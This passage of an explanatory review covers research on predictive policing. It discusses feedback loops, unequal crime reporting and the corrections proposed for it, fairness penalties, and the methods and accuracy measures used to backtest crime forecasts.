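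The repair depends on conditions that a police force may not meet. It corrects for how often officers visit an area but not for what they do there. If officers search people twice as readily in A as in B, the corrected records will show twice as much crime in A for as long as the difference lasts. Every area also needs some patrols, because the repair scales up discovered incidents and an unpatrolled area has none. The urn model ensures that every area gets some by sending the officer out at random, whereas the Los Angeles software marked the top twenty squares. Finally, the force has to know which incidents its officers discovered and how long they spent in each place, but many forecasting systems use data that mix discovered incidents with reported ones. Ensign and colleagues warn that the repair may fail if reports and discoveries do not follow true crime rates.

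### The Oakland drug study and its critics

The Oakland figures come from *To predict and serve?* (2016), the study by the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac that first drew wide attention to feedback loops in predictive policing. They wanted to compare police records with a measure of crime that did not come from the police, so they chose drug offences, because a large US health survey asks people about drug use. They combined the 2011 survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents matching Oakland's demographics, to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a city grid.

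Police had recorded drug crime mainly in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, both poor and largely non-White. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, but the estimated number of drug users varied mostly with population density. In the figures that Ensign and colleagues borrowed, police had 609 incidents on file for the busiest area and seven for the randomly chosen one, a ratio of 87 to 1, whereas estimated drug use differed by a factor of 1.6.

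Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 to see which squares it would have flagged. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. Low-income households would also have experienced a disproportionate share of the targeted policing.

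None of this involved feedback, since the algorithm only passed on a pattern already in the records. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers sent to a flagged square would find 20% more crime there, and they added the extra crimes to the next day's data. The predicted crime rate in flagged squares then rose increasingly far above the rate elsewhere, compared with a run on the original data. Some divergence was inevitable because the extra records could only come from flagged squares. The 20% figure was assumed, but it is at least plausible for drugs, given the 15% rise in detected drug incidents during the Philadelphia foot patrols.

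Critics replied that the police did not use the software this way. The study did not involve PredPol's actual predictions, as The Markup (2021) notes, and the company advised against forecasting drug crime. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) adds that most such systems use data on crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and robbery. A loop there would send officers to places where residents were already calling for help. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm, so they had a stake in the question, but the mixed urn supports their point.

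Lum and Isaac answered in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where they worked on the study. They said they had chosen drug crime because it was the only offence for which they had an independent measure, and that they meant their argument to apply to any model trained on unadjusted police records. They also pointed out that the US National Institute of Justice had asked entrants in a forecasting competition to predict drug crime. In *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which PredPol's lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict for San Francisco's police. The Markup later found that a few of PredPol's customers did forecast drug crime.

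This reply shows that drug forecasts were a real possibility, but not that the Oakland result carries over to burglary. HRDAG argues that reports from residents are uneven too. That may be true, but uneven reporting is a different problem from patrols that generate their own records. The two sides disagree less about drugs than the exchange suggests, because Brantingham and colleagues accept that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or offences that leave officers a lot of discretion.

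The other objection is that the map of drug users, which is based on survey estimates, places each person at home, but people may buy or use drugs elsewhere. Lum and Isaac respond that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings, and that about 65% of the incidents in the police data were for possession rather than dealing. They add that the feedback result does not depend on the map.

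The feedback result is right, but the defence of the map is weaker. An indoor offence may take place at a party or a club rather than at the user's address, and the remaining third of the incidents may well cluster around a few street markets. The estimates could not reveal such a market because they reflect who lives in a square, not what happens there. Some of the 200-fold gap could therefore be a real difference in where people deal and carry drugs. The finding that drug use is similar across racial groups does not depend on location, so it better supports the claim that drug forecasts would burden Black residents disproportionately.

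### Hot spots from random crime

In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) asked whether a feedback loop could start without the initial bias in Oakland's records. They scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares, so that no square was more dangerous than another. Without extra patrols, police recorded about 30% of crimes. Patrols raised that share where PredPol's algorithm predicted more crime, especially in squares with predictions far above average. The algorithm trained on the new records each day.

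Patrols went to squares that happened to have a few more crimes than usual, recorded more crime there, and kept returning because of those records. The effect was visible by day 10. By day 48 the squares had separated into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one, although crime was still random. The same mechanism operates in the urn with equal crime rates, where the long-run split depends on early luck.

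The size of the effect depended on how much crime there was and how much patrols added to the records. When police recorded more crime by default and patrols added little, the two groups did not form. Recording rates also limit how far this kind of loop can go. Suppose two squares have the same amount of crime, and police record 20% of it in the one without patrols and 50% in the most heavily patrolled one. Recorded crime in the patrolled square can then average at most 2.5 times that in the other. In an urn model that counts only incidents discovered by patrols, one neighbourhood can end up with nearly all the recorded crime.

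Some runs also used unrealistic amounts of crime. In one, Chapman and colleagues placed 16,000 crimes a day on the grid, or ten in every square, far more than almost any city block has. When they switched to lower counts based on British police data, the feedback loop weakened, but there were so few incidents that recorded crime had little relation to true crime. They consider that test inconclusive about feedback, though it suggests that random noise may be the algorithm's main problem in quiet areas.

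Chapman and colleagues conclude that the choice of model can create bias even with unbiased data. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, dispute this using Chapman and colleagues' own results. In those results, the same algorithm produced no false hot spots from random crime when the simulated patrols generated no records. The feedback loop therefore needs both patrols that change the data and a model that reacts to recent records. Semsar and colleagues also describe a 2017 study in which Brantingham altered the crime counts that this type of model learns from. Adding 10% more crimes noticeably shifted the model's estimated parameters, but a larger share of crimes had to be removed to have a noticeable effect.

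### Predictive policing against hot spots policing in Baltimore

Feedback loops could also arise without forecasting software, because police forces usually send officers to places with many past crimes. Semsar and colleagues compared this practice with forecasting software using real crime records from Baltimore. They simulated 300 days from 1 January 2019 with three methods: PredPol's algorithm, a kernel density map of the past month's crime, and a kernel density map that used at least a year of records. The one-month map is the closest to ordinary hot spots policing. The longer map gave the simpler method as much data as PredPol had.

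They ran each method 20 times in each of eight settings. The settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crime or only aggravated assault), and the data used (crimes detected by officers, with or without residents' reports). Residents reported 40% of crimes. In every neighbourhood, each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime, so two officers would detect 75% and three 87.5%. The police then used the crimes they had detected or heard about to allocate the next day's patrols.

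PredPol performed best on average. Patrols guided by it detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. PredPol also produced the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in their average share of officers in five settings. When Semsar and colleagues compared each neighbourhood's share of officers with its share of crime, PredPol produced the smallest racial gap in six.

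PredPol's advantage tended to shrink over time. On the first day it detected the most crime in four of the eight settings, but by the last day the longer kernel map was ahead in six. Inequality between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under the one-month map and in three under the longer map. In most settings, both measures of inequality between neighbourhoods and one of the two racial measures grew fastest under PredPol. The other racial measure, the gap in the average share of officers, changed fastest under the one-month map.

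A city that retrained PredPol for years might therefore do worse than one that used a simple map of long-term crime, but the 300-day simulation is too short to tell. Semsar and colleagues did not extend it because changes in the real pattern of crime would have been hard to separate from the effects of feedback. Such changes, including seasonal ones, also affect the trends within the 300 days.

Whether Black or White neighbourhoods gained patrols depended on which crimes the data covered. The study counted a neighbourhood as over-policed if its share of officers exceeded its share of crime. With data on aggravated assault, nine of the ten neighbourhoods that PredPol most often over-policed were Black. With data on all crime, eight of the ten were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton, and patrols mostly shifted towards White neighbourhoods over the 300 days. Thefts in shopping and nightlife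 districts may explain part of this, though the study did not test it. Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most simulations. The result contradicts the common assumption that feedback always increases patrols in Black areas, but it doesn't show that Baltimore's police over-patrolled White areas, because the officers were simulated.

Some of the study's design choices probably exaggerate feedback. The simulation gives an officer a 50% chance of detecting each crime in a neighbourhood, but no real patrol finds half of a neighbourhood's burglaries in progress. Semsar and colleagues also measure accuracy as the share of crimes that patrols detect, so this unrealistic figure affects their comparison of methods. They treat recorded crime as all crime and apply one reporting rate to every neighbourhood and offence. They acknowledge that their measure of true crime therefore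 includes any bias in Baltimore's original records.

Another simulation from the same year shows that such results can vary greatly with the year studied and the number of officers. Barman and Barman (2026), in *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing*, trained a neural network to place 60 officers in a pattern similar to that of past crime. They divided the detection rate for crimes assigned to Black residents by the rate for crimes assigned to White residents. In Baltimore this ratio averaged 0.95 for 2017, 0.08 for 2018 and 15,714 for 2019, and in Chicago it was 0.22 for 2022. The 2019 ratio was so large because the rate for White residents was close to zero in most months; the two rates differed by 1.6 percentage points that year. In a separate test on 2019 data, the ratio fell from 7.7 with 30 officers to 0.08 with 60, which reversed the direction of the disparity. Barman and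 Barman retrained the network each month on all recorded crime, not on what their simulated officers had found, so their study contains no feedback loop.

Researchers can address this sensitivity by systematically varying the uncertain assumptions. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) proposes running a simulation many times under each combination of plausible settings and ranking the settings by how much they affect long-term fairness. Predictive policing is one of its three test cases. A police force could use such a ranking to decide what to measure first, such as how many additional incidents a patrol records.

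### Deterrence and other missing effects

The most important omission from these policing simulations is deterrence. In the urn model, Chapman and colleagues' grid and the Baltimore study, officers find crime but never prevent it, even though prevention is the main reason to send them. Brantingham and colleagues cite experiments in which police presence alone reduced crime. The effects lasted for some time after the officers left and spread to nearby streets.

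Deterrence can reverse the direction of a feedback loop. Patrols add incidents that officers discover to the records, but they also prevent crimes that victims would have reported. If patrols add more records than they prevent, recorded crime rises and the forecast leads police to send more patrols. If they prevent more than they add, recorded crime falls and the forecast leads police to move patrols elsewhere. The Philadelphia foot patrols could have had either effect, depending on whether the forecast was of drug crime or of violence.

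In the Oakland example, if residents report all the crime in the data and a visit prevents a fifth of the day's crime in the area visited (a figure invented for illustration), the busiest area's long-run share of patrols is 56.0%. Without deterrence, it would be the correct share, 56.7%. Feedback in this case pulls patrols slightly towards an even split rather than towards the busiest area.

Patrols may also affect whether victims call the police, although the urn model assumes they don't. Isaac cites a 1998 study of 26 large American cities by the economist Steven Levitt, who found that 10% more officers per resident was associated with a rise of about 1.5% in the reporting rate for household theft. If the same holds for patrols within a city, reported incidents also contribute to the feedback loop, but only weakly. The simulations also assume that officers go where the forecast sends them.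 In the Los Angeles trial, officers visited the marked squares when they had free time during their shifts, which would have weakened any feedback loop.

None of these studies compares its simulated records with those of a city before and after its police adopted forecasts. They show which conditions produce a feedback loop but do not measure how strong the loop was anywhere. A stable list of flagged squares does not prove that a loop exists either, because places with lasting crime problems would also produce one.

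Successful patrols create a different problem because they lower the crime counts used in later forecasts. Suppose patrols cut burglaries in one map square from ten a month to five. A model trained on the new records will forecast five, which is correct while the patrols continue. If commanders then move the officers to a square with a higher forecast, burglaries in the first square may return to ten, twice the number forecast. A council that uses the same forecast to decide who gets free window locks could also pass over tenants in the first square because the patrols had been protecting them.

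## Simulations of unequal crime reporting, and attempts to correct for it

A forecast can rank areas in the wrong order even if every record comes from a victim's report rather than an officer's discovery. Suppose area A has 100 burglaries a year and its residents report 30% of them, while area B has 60 and its residents report 70%. The police then have records of 30 burglaries in A and 42 in B, so a model trained on these records ranks B first. If commanders divide patrols in proportion to the forecast, B gets 58% of the patrols but has 37.5% of the burglaries. If a council distributes window locks in the same proportions, tenants in A get less than their share for the same reason.

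The records reverse the true order whenever the ratio of the reporting rates exceeds the ratio of the crime counts. Here those ratios are 2.3 (70/30) and 1.7 (100/60). The correction that Ensign and colleagues proposed for feedback loops would not help, because it adjusts only the incidents that officers discover. More data would not help either, because ten years of records would still contain about 300 burglaries for A and 420 for B.

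### A simulated Bogotá

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested how far unequal reporting could move hot spots around a city. Their simulated police data include only crimes that victims report. The simulation is modeled on Bogotá because the city's chamber of commerce regularly surveys about 10,000 residents and has published results for each of the 19 urban districts, local figures that few cities have. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims of crime ranged from 5% to 18% across districts, and the share of those victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

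Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of daily crime with a self-exciting point process like PredPol's. Background crime came from 14 centres spread evenly over the map. They then deleted crimes at random until each district had one-fortieth of the number implied by its population and victimisation rate, a scale chosen to save computing time. They treated the remaining crimes as the true crime, and produced the police data by keeping each one with a probability equal to its district's reporting rate. The simulation had no patrols, so officers neither discovered nor deterred crime.

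They trained one self-exciting model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones, using about four years of data. For each of the next 189 days, they used each model to select the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime, which together cover 5.7% of the city. They repeated this 50 times. Because the models closely resembled the process that generated the crimes, errors should come mainly from the missing reports.

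The model trained on all the crimes picked about the right number of squares in every district. The model trained on reported crimes moved hot spots towards districts where victims call the police more often. In Usaquén, which has the lowest reporting rate, it picked on average 20.4% of the correct number of squares. In Kennedy it picked 126.1%, or about 3.3 squares too many.

The table compares four districts. The numbers of victims and reports follow from the population and the survey rates. The last column gives the lowest true crime rate at which the model trained on reported crimes flagged a square. This rate is averaged over days and runs, and is in crimes per day at the simulation's reduced scale.

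| District | Reporting rate | Victims in half a year | Reports | True crime rate needed to flag a square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 13% | 90,400 | 11,700 | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 15% | 44,900 | 6,700 | 0.73 |
| Kennedy | 28% | 141,500 | 39,600 | 0.27 |
| Puente Aranda | 32% | 36,200 | 11,600 | 0.32 |

The districts of Rafael Uribe Uribe and Puente Aranda are real counterparts to areas A and B. Rafael Uribe Uribe had 24% more victims than Puente Aranda, but Puente Aranda produced 72% more reports. The true crime level required for a square to get onto the list was 2.7 times as high in Rafael Uribe Uribe as in Kennedy. When the model used all crimes, not just reported ones, this threshold was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots.

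Akpinar and colleagues repeated the test with a moving average, which forecasts each square from its own past counts and gives recent days more weight. It produced similar distortions, so a police force could not avoid the problem by switching to this simpler model.

The districts that lost hot spots varied in wealth. Usaquén is one of the wealthiest in Bogotá, while Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also has a low reporting rate of 17%. The districts with too many predicted hot spots ranged from middle-class Antonio Nariño to working-class Kennedy. In other cities, reporting may follow income or ethnicity more closely.

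The size of the shifts is also specific to Bogotá, where the highest district reporting rate is 2.5 times the lowest. The shifts would be smaller in a city whose rates ranged from 40% to 50%. The survey recorded where victims live, but the simulation applies each district's reporting rate to the crimes committed there. If a Usaquén resident is robbed in the city centre, the robbery counts towards Usaquén's reporting rate, not the centre's.

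### Dividing by the reporting rate

The obvious remedy is to divide each forecast by the local reporting rate. For areas A and B, this gives the true figures, 30/0.3 = 100 and 42/0.7 = 60. Akpinar and colleagues tried this for Bogotá with the exact district rates they had used to create the data, which no police force would know.

The rescaled model flagged roughly the right number of squares in many districts, but often the wrong ones. In Usaquén, it flagged squares with visibly too little true crime to be flagged by the model trained on all the crimes. In Engativá, rescaling moved the threshold further from the correct one.

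Rescaling multiplies the count for every square in a district by the same factor, which also magnifies random variation in who reports. At Usaquén's reporting rate, each report counts as 7.7 crimes. If two squares there have ten crimes each, one may produce a single report and the other three, giving rescaled counts of 8 and 23. The rescaled count for a square with ten crimes is typically off by about 8 in Usaquén, compared with 4.5 in Antonio Nariño, where a third of victims report. Squares in Usaquén are therefore more likely to get onto the list by chance.

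A real police force would also have to estimate the reporting rate. If the survey's respondents were spread evenly over the districts, about 95 of those in Usaquén had been victims, so the 13% reporting rate there has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Within one standard error, each report could represent 6 to 11 crimes. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a full correction would require a reporting rate for every square, which means separate surveys of hundreds of tiny areas. District rates are more useful for district-level decisions, such as how to divide a victim-support budget.

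*Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (Das, Banerjee and Sun, 2025) uses the same district rates earlier, while fitting the model. Its program picks trial parameters for a self-exciting process, simulates crimes from it and deletes them at each district's known non-reporting rate. A neural network is trained to distinguish the remaining crimes from the police data, and the program adjusts the parameters to make the two harder to tell apart. In a simulated Bogotá, eight of the ten squares with the highest forecasts were also in the top ten when the forecasts used the true parameters. Over 27 versions of the simulation, this overlap averaged 74.8%.

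The test conditions were favourable because the program was given the reporting rates and the form of the true process, and it trained on 10,000 independent histories of the city, whereas a police force has one. The score compares squares by expected reported crime, so it is evidence that the method roughly recovers the crime process, but not that patrols or services would reach the squares with the most true crime. Das and colleagues add that if the reporting rates are unknown, the data may not determine the parameters.

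### Brantingham's test of altered records

*The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, by the anthropologist and PredPol co-founder Brantingham, reports a more reassuring result. Brantingham asked how officers' prejudice would enter crime records. An officer biased against a victim might downgrade a burglary to vandalism, which removes it from a burglary forecast. An officer biased against a suspect might upgrade a trespass to a burglary. Since most crimes reach the police through victims, Brantingham expects downgrading to be much more common than upgrading, so biased officers would mostly cause too little policing in the affected areas.

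To measure the effect on a forecast, Brantingham simulated 620 crimes from a self-exciting process with known parameters, deleted between 2% and 20% of them at random and fitted the model again, five times at each level. Brantingham also fitted the model to five unaltered simulations to see how much the estimates varied by chance. The estimated background rate fell steadily as more crimes were deleted, but the average estimates nearly always stayed within one standard deviation of the unaltered ones until the deletions reached about 20%. When Brantingham added crimes instead, the estimates left that range once the additions exceeded about 5%.

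Akpinar and colleagues found large effects partly because they removed far more crime. Between 67% and 87% of crimes in a Bogotá district were missing from the simulated police data. The two studies also measured different things. Brantingham altered one series of crimes for one location and looked at the model's parameters, with no second location for comparison. Losing 20% of crimes everywhere leaves a ranking of locations intact, but a much smaller loss in one place can change it. If the last square on a patrol list has 5% more crime than the next one down, downgrading 5% of its crimes swaps them. Brantingham makes a similar point about squares near the cut-off and concedes that deleting crimes uniformly at random "is not particularly realistic".

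Chance variation is also too lenient a benchmark. With Brantingham's parameters, the number of crimes in a series of this length varies by about 10% by chance, so a 10% loss is hard to notice in one square. Chance errors average out over squares and years, so in a neighbourhood of 100 such squares they would change the total by only about 1%. If officers downgraded a tenth of the crimes throughout the neighbourhood, however, the total would still be 10% too low.

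### Why records cannot reveal the reporting rate

Recorded crime (R) equals true crime (C) multiplied by the chance that a crime is recorded (a), so R = aC. The 42 burglaries on file for area B could be 70% of 60 burglaries, 30% of 140 or all of 42. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that different explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind can't show which is right.

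*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves, for a simple case, that recorded counts alone cannot separate the rate of incidents from the probability that each is recorded. If incidents occur at random at a constant rate Λ and each enters the records with probability p, the recorded count follows a Poisson distribution with mean Λp per unit of time. Longer records therefore give a more precise estimate of the product Λp, but not of either factor. The patterns in a self-exciting process carry some further information, since deleting crimes at random breaks up clusters, but an analyst can use it only by assuming that the model of clustering is right.

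Every correction therefore needs information from outside the counts. Dividing by the reporting rate requires a survey to estimate that rate. *Modelling underreported spatio-temporal crime events* (Riascos Villegas, Ñungo and colleagues, 2023) uses police visits instead. Each day its algorithm sends officers to at most a tenth of Bogotá's grid squares, balancing those with the most known crime against those it has seldom checked. For the other squares it has only residents' reports. It estimates both true crime and the reporting rate by comparing, over time, what officers find in a square with what residents report there.

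The method rests on what Riascos Villegas and colleagues call a "strong assumption", that visiting officers learn of every crime in the square. That might hold for fights in a public plaza but is unlikely to hold for burglary. If officers miss half the crimes, the method treats that half as crimes that never happened. The test with real data had a similar limit, because it took police records and emergency calls, minus duplicates, as the true total and so left out every crime that nobody reported through either channel. Even against this incomplete total, the estimated reporting rates were off by up to 0.2 in most squares, as much as the gap between Bogotá's best- and worst-reporting districts in the 2014 survey.

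### Neural networks that estimate under-reporting

In *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024) use a neural network with two branches. One predicts the true number of crimes in a census tract the next day from past recorded crime and mobile-phone data on people's movements. The other estimates the tract's reporting rate from census data. For property crime it uses poverty and unemployment, and for violent crime it uses a longer list that includes poverty, the share of foreign-born residents and the share of households headed by women with children. Wu and Frias-Martinez train both branches together so that the product of their outputs matches recorded crime. To make forecasts, they drop the reporting branch and flag tracts whose predicted true crime is above the city average.

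The researchers trained the network on data from Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago for the first seven months of 2020 and tested it on the last five. In each city, they compared White residents with three minority groups on four measures of fairness, for a total of 48 comparisons per type of crime. Adding the reporting branch to the network narrowed the gap between groups by more than 5% in 69% of the comparisons for property crime and 85% for violent crime.

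Accuracy mostly fell. Wu and Frias-Martinez measured it with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged tracts that had a recorded crime with the share of tracts with recorded crime that the model flagged. For property crime, the score stayed at 0.362 in Chicago but dropped from 0.543 to 0.444 in Minneapolis. For violent crime in Austin, it dropped from 0.201 to 0.151. These declines are hard to interpret because the test counts only recorded crime. The score falls when a model correctly flags a tract whose crime went unreported, just as it does when the model is wrong. Wu and Frias-Martinez acknowledge that they have no ground truth for the crimes they try to predict.

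The network still has the identification problem. If a tract has four recorded crimes, the branches can produce ten true crimes and a reporting rate of 40%, or five and 80%, and both fit equally well. The network separates the two factors by letting poverty affect only reporting, and past crime and movement affect only true crime. But poverty may well be related to crime itself, and past recorded crime already depends on reporting. Where those assumptions fail, the network can treat a real difference in crime as a difference in reporting, or the reverse.

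The direction of the correction is also puzzling. The research that Wu and Frias-Martinez cite suggests that disadvantaged communities report less crime. If so, a correction should add the missing crimes back and flag more tracts there, but this one reduced the share of minority residents living in flagged tracts. That could still be right, since the police learn of at least as large a share of violence against Black victims as against White ones, according to the US victim survey. The fairness scores can't show whether it is right, because three of the four measures treat recorded crime as the truth. Wu and Frias-Martinez also tested a network that did not estimate reporting and was simply penalised for predicting different amounts of crime per person for minority and White residents. It also improved fairness in most comparisons, 58% for property crime and 71% for violent crime.

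### Comparing areas that resemble each other

Another way to estimate unreported events is to assume that similar places should have similar records. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) does this for problems that residents report to a city. It assumes that events in neighbouring areas are correlated, so a tract with few reports surrounded by tracts with many probably has unreported events. The model predicted future reports more accurately than models without this assumption. The assumption is riskier for crime, because one block can have a serious burglary problem while the next has none.

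*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues, November 2026) proposes comparing areas across a whole city. The researchers assigned 1.86 million crime records from Mexico City's prosecutors, dated from 2016 to January 2025, to 1,058 hexagons. Each hexagon's profile covers the times and days when crimes occurred, the mix of offences, how long victims took to report them and the long-term trend. A neural network converts the profiles into coordinates that place similar hexagons close together. The method then measures how far each hexagon's profile is from the average profile of the 32 hexagons most similar to it. The researchers flagged the 5% with the largest differences, or 53 hexagons.

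The list was stable, with 45 of its 53 hexagons staying on it every time when they varied the number of similar hexagons from 10 to 45. The top five all had fewer crimes than expected from similar hexagons. One in Milpa Alta, on the city's southern edge, had 33 crimes against an expected 60, and one in Miguel Hidalgo had 36 against 80.

A stable list may not identify places where crime is under-reported. The top five hexagons had between 32 and 45 records each over about nine years, barely above the minimum of 30 for inclusion, while the average hexagon had about 1,750. A profile built from 33 crimes spread over 24 hours and dozens of other features will look unusual by chance. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues point out that local land use, policing or administrative boundaries could also make a profile unusual, and that the method cannot distinguish these causes from under-reporting.

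The method can also miss under-reporting altogether. The profiles describe proportions, such as the share of crimes that are thefts or that happen at night. If victims in a hexagon report 30% of crimes of every kind at every hour, the proportions are the same as if they had reported every crime. Areas A and B would have identical profiles if their burglaries followed the same daily and weekly pattern. The method also doesn't detect a problem that similar areas share. If residents of every informal settlement distrust the police equally, each settlement will look normal compared with the others.

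Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues present the scores as a way to decide where to investigate, not as estimates of missing crime. A city could use them to choose where to run a local victim survey, preferably after excluding hexagons with few records.

### Equal patrol shares as a fairness goal

Some methods change forecasts without trying to estimate the true amount of crime. *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (Mohler, Raje and colleagues, 2018) describes the change that PredPol considered but did not adopt.

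An ordinary self-exciting model chooses the parameters that make the past crime records most likely, by maximising a quantity L, the log-likelihood. Mohler and colleagues instead maximise

L − χF, where F = Σ (pₘ − pₘ′)².

Here pₘ is the amount of patrol per resident that group m receives if officers go to the flagged squares, and the sum runs over all pairs of groups. F is zero when pₘ is the same for every group. The weight χ sets how much accuracy the model gives up to reduce F. The background rate in each square depends partly on how many Black, Hispanic and White people live there, so changing the weights on those numbers can shift patrols between groups.

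The model, trained on crime in Indianapolis in 2012, flagged 50 squares, each 300 metres wide, on every day of 2013. Without the penalty, Black residents received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as White residents, depending on the offence, and Hispanic residents received two to four times as much. With the penalty, patrol per person was nearly equal for robbery and vehicle theft, but the minority groups still received 20% to 35% more for assault and burglary.

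The penalty made the forecasts much less accurate. Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy with the prediction accuracy index, which is the share of crime captured by flagged areas divided by the share of the territory flagged. The index was 30% to 250% higher without the penalty. Since both models flagged the same number of squares, the penalised one captured between 23% and 71% less recorded crime. In *New preprint*, the criminologist Wheeler (2018) built equal shares into a patrol plan by a different method and found a similar loss in a hypothetical example, from 30 crimes to 17.

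The penalty uses census data on who lives where, but no data on who reports crime. Suppose that areas A and B have equal populations, each from a different ethnic group, and that 62.5% of crime happens in A. If the city wants patrols to follow true crime, A should get 62.5% of them. If victims reported 30% of crimes in A and 70% in B, A would get only 42% of patrols based on the records. The penalty would equalize the two shares, raising A's to 50%, which is closer to the correct figure. But if victims in both areas reported half of all crimes, A's share based on the records would already be correct, and the penalty would still cut it from 62.5% to 50%, leaving A's residents with too little protection.

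Mohler and colleagues recognise that the penalty may remove some of the bias if biased arrests inflate the records for minority areas, but that it diverts police from victims if people there do suffer more crime. They leave it to others to work out which applies in a given city.

Even if the forecasts are accurate, a city may still have good reasons to want equal patrol shares, for instance to keep one group from bearing most of the unjustified stops. Better crime data would not remove the need to decide how to distribute that burden. Equal shares would be harder to defend for a service that people want, because equal numbers of victim-support places per resident would leave the areas with the most victims short of places. For patrols, Wheeler suggests that a police department could use such constraints more modestly, to at least ensure that its forecasts do not make existing racial disparities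 worse.

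## Tests of place forecasts on past data

A police force considering a forecasting model can check how well it would have done in earlier years. In this test, called a backtest, an analyst trains the model on older records and scores its forecasts against later records that were not used in training. A backtest is cheap, and it can show that an expensive product does no better than a list of the blocks with the most recorded crime the year before. But it measures only how well the model predicts recorded crime, not crime that is missing from the records.

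### How to run a fair test

Suppose a city wants to know whether a model could have predicted which squares would have the most burglaries in 2025. The analyst first fixes every setting, including how often to re-estimate the model's parameters. Using only the records that police held on 31 December 2024, the model flags squares for the first week of January. The analyst counts the burglaries that police later recorded in those squares for that week, adds the week's records to the training data and repeats the process for the next week. A year of records yields 52 tests.

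A test on past data can easily include information from after the forecast date. Police may reclassify a theft as a burglary weeks later, and a database downloaded today contains the corrected version. Data on a place's surroundings can cause the same problem. In *Mapping the Risk Terrain for Crime Using Machine Learning*, Wheeler and Steenbeek (2020) forecast robberies in Dallas partly from the locations of businesses and other features. They acknowledge that some of this data was more recent than the crimes, but they considered the risk small because zoning keeps such features in place for years.

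The analyst should also choose the model's settings on a different period from the one used for final scoring. Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues (2018, *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods*) tried a very large number of combinations of square size, time window and smoothing for crime in Portland, Oregon. More than 40% of the combinations scored zero for one-week forecasts of car theft and burglary. If an analyst tries thousands of combinations on the test weeks and reports the best one, part of the reported score is luck. Flaxman and colleagues avoided this by choosing their settings on earlier years.

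One test period is rarely enough, because crime in small squares is erratic. Flaxman and colleagues repeated their one-week forecast for 13 consecutive weeks, and the scores varied widely. Joshi, D'Ath and colleagues (2020), in *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime*, recommend reporting the standard deviation of a model's accuracy along with its average. Analysts can then check whether one model beats another consistently or only in a few lucky weeks.

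The last requirement is a simple baseline, such as ranking squares by last year's crime counts. The analyst runs it on the same weeks and grid as the forecast, and flags the same number of squares. If patrols can cover 20 squares a shift, both methods should flag 20.

These conditions are often hard to check in published research. *A systematic review on spatial crime forecasting* (Kounadi, Ristea and colleagues, 2020) covered 32 studies from 2000 to 2018. Half split their data into a training set and a test set. Twenty-one left at least one basic detail unclear, such as the number of crimes or the size of the squares.

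### Four measures of accuracy

Let N be the number of crimes in the test period and n the number that fell in flagged squares. Let f be the flagged share of the territory, and n* the largest number of crimes that any selection of squares with the same total area would have contained. The main measures are then:

- Capture rate = n / N, the share of crimes that fell in flagged squares.
- Hit rate = the share of flagged squares in which at least one crime occurred.
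- Prediction accuracy index (PAI) = (n / N) / f.
- Prediction efficiency index (PEI) = n / n*.

Studies use different names for these measures. Criminologists often call the capture rate the "hit rate", while The Markup's figures for Plainfield, New Jersey, are the share of predictions that came true. A PAI of 10 means that the flagged squares had ten times the crime per unit of area of the whole city. A PEI of 1 means that no other choice of squares with the same total area could have captured more crime.

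The invented figures below show how the ranking of two models can reverse. The city had 1,000 squares of equal size and 100 burglaries in the test month. The ten squares with the most burglaries had 30 in total, and the top 30 squares had 54.

| | Model X, 10 squares | Model Y, 30 squares | Model Y, its top 10 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglaries captured | 12 | 27 | 14 |
| Capture rate | 12% | 27% | 14% |
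| Flagged squares with a burglary | 6 of 10 | 15 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| PAI | 12 | 9 | 14 |
| PEI | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Model X has the better PAI and hit rate, while Model Y has the better capture rate and PEI. The measures rank the models differently only because the models flagged different numbers of squares. If the police can patrol only ten squares, the analyst should compare the first column with the last, and in that comparison Model Y scores higher on every measure. Mohler and Porter point out in *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts* that PAI and PEI are equivalent once the flagged area is fixed.

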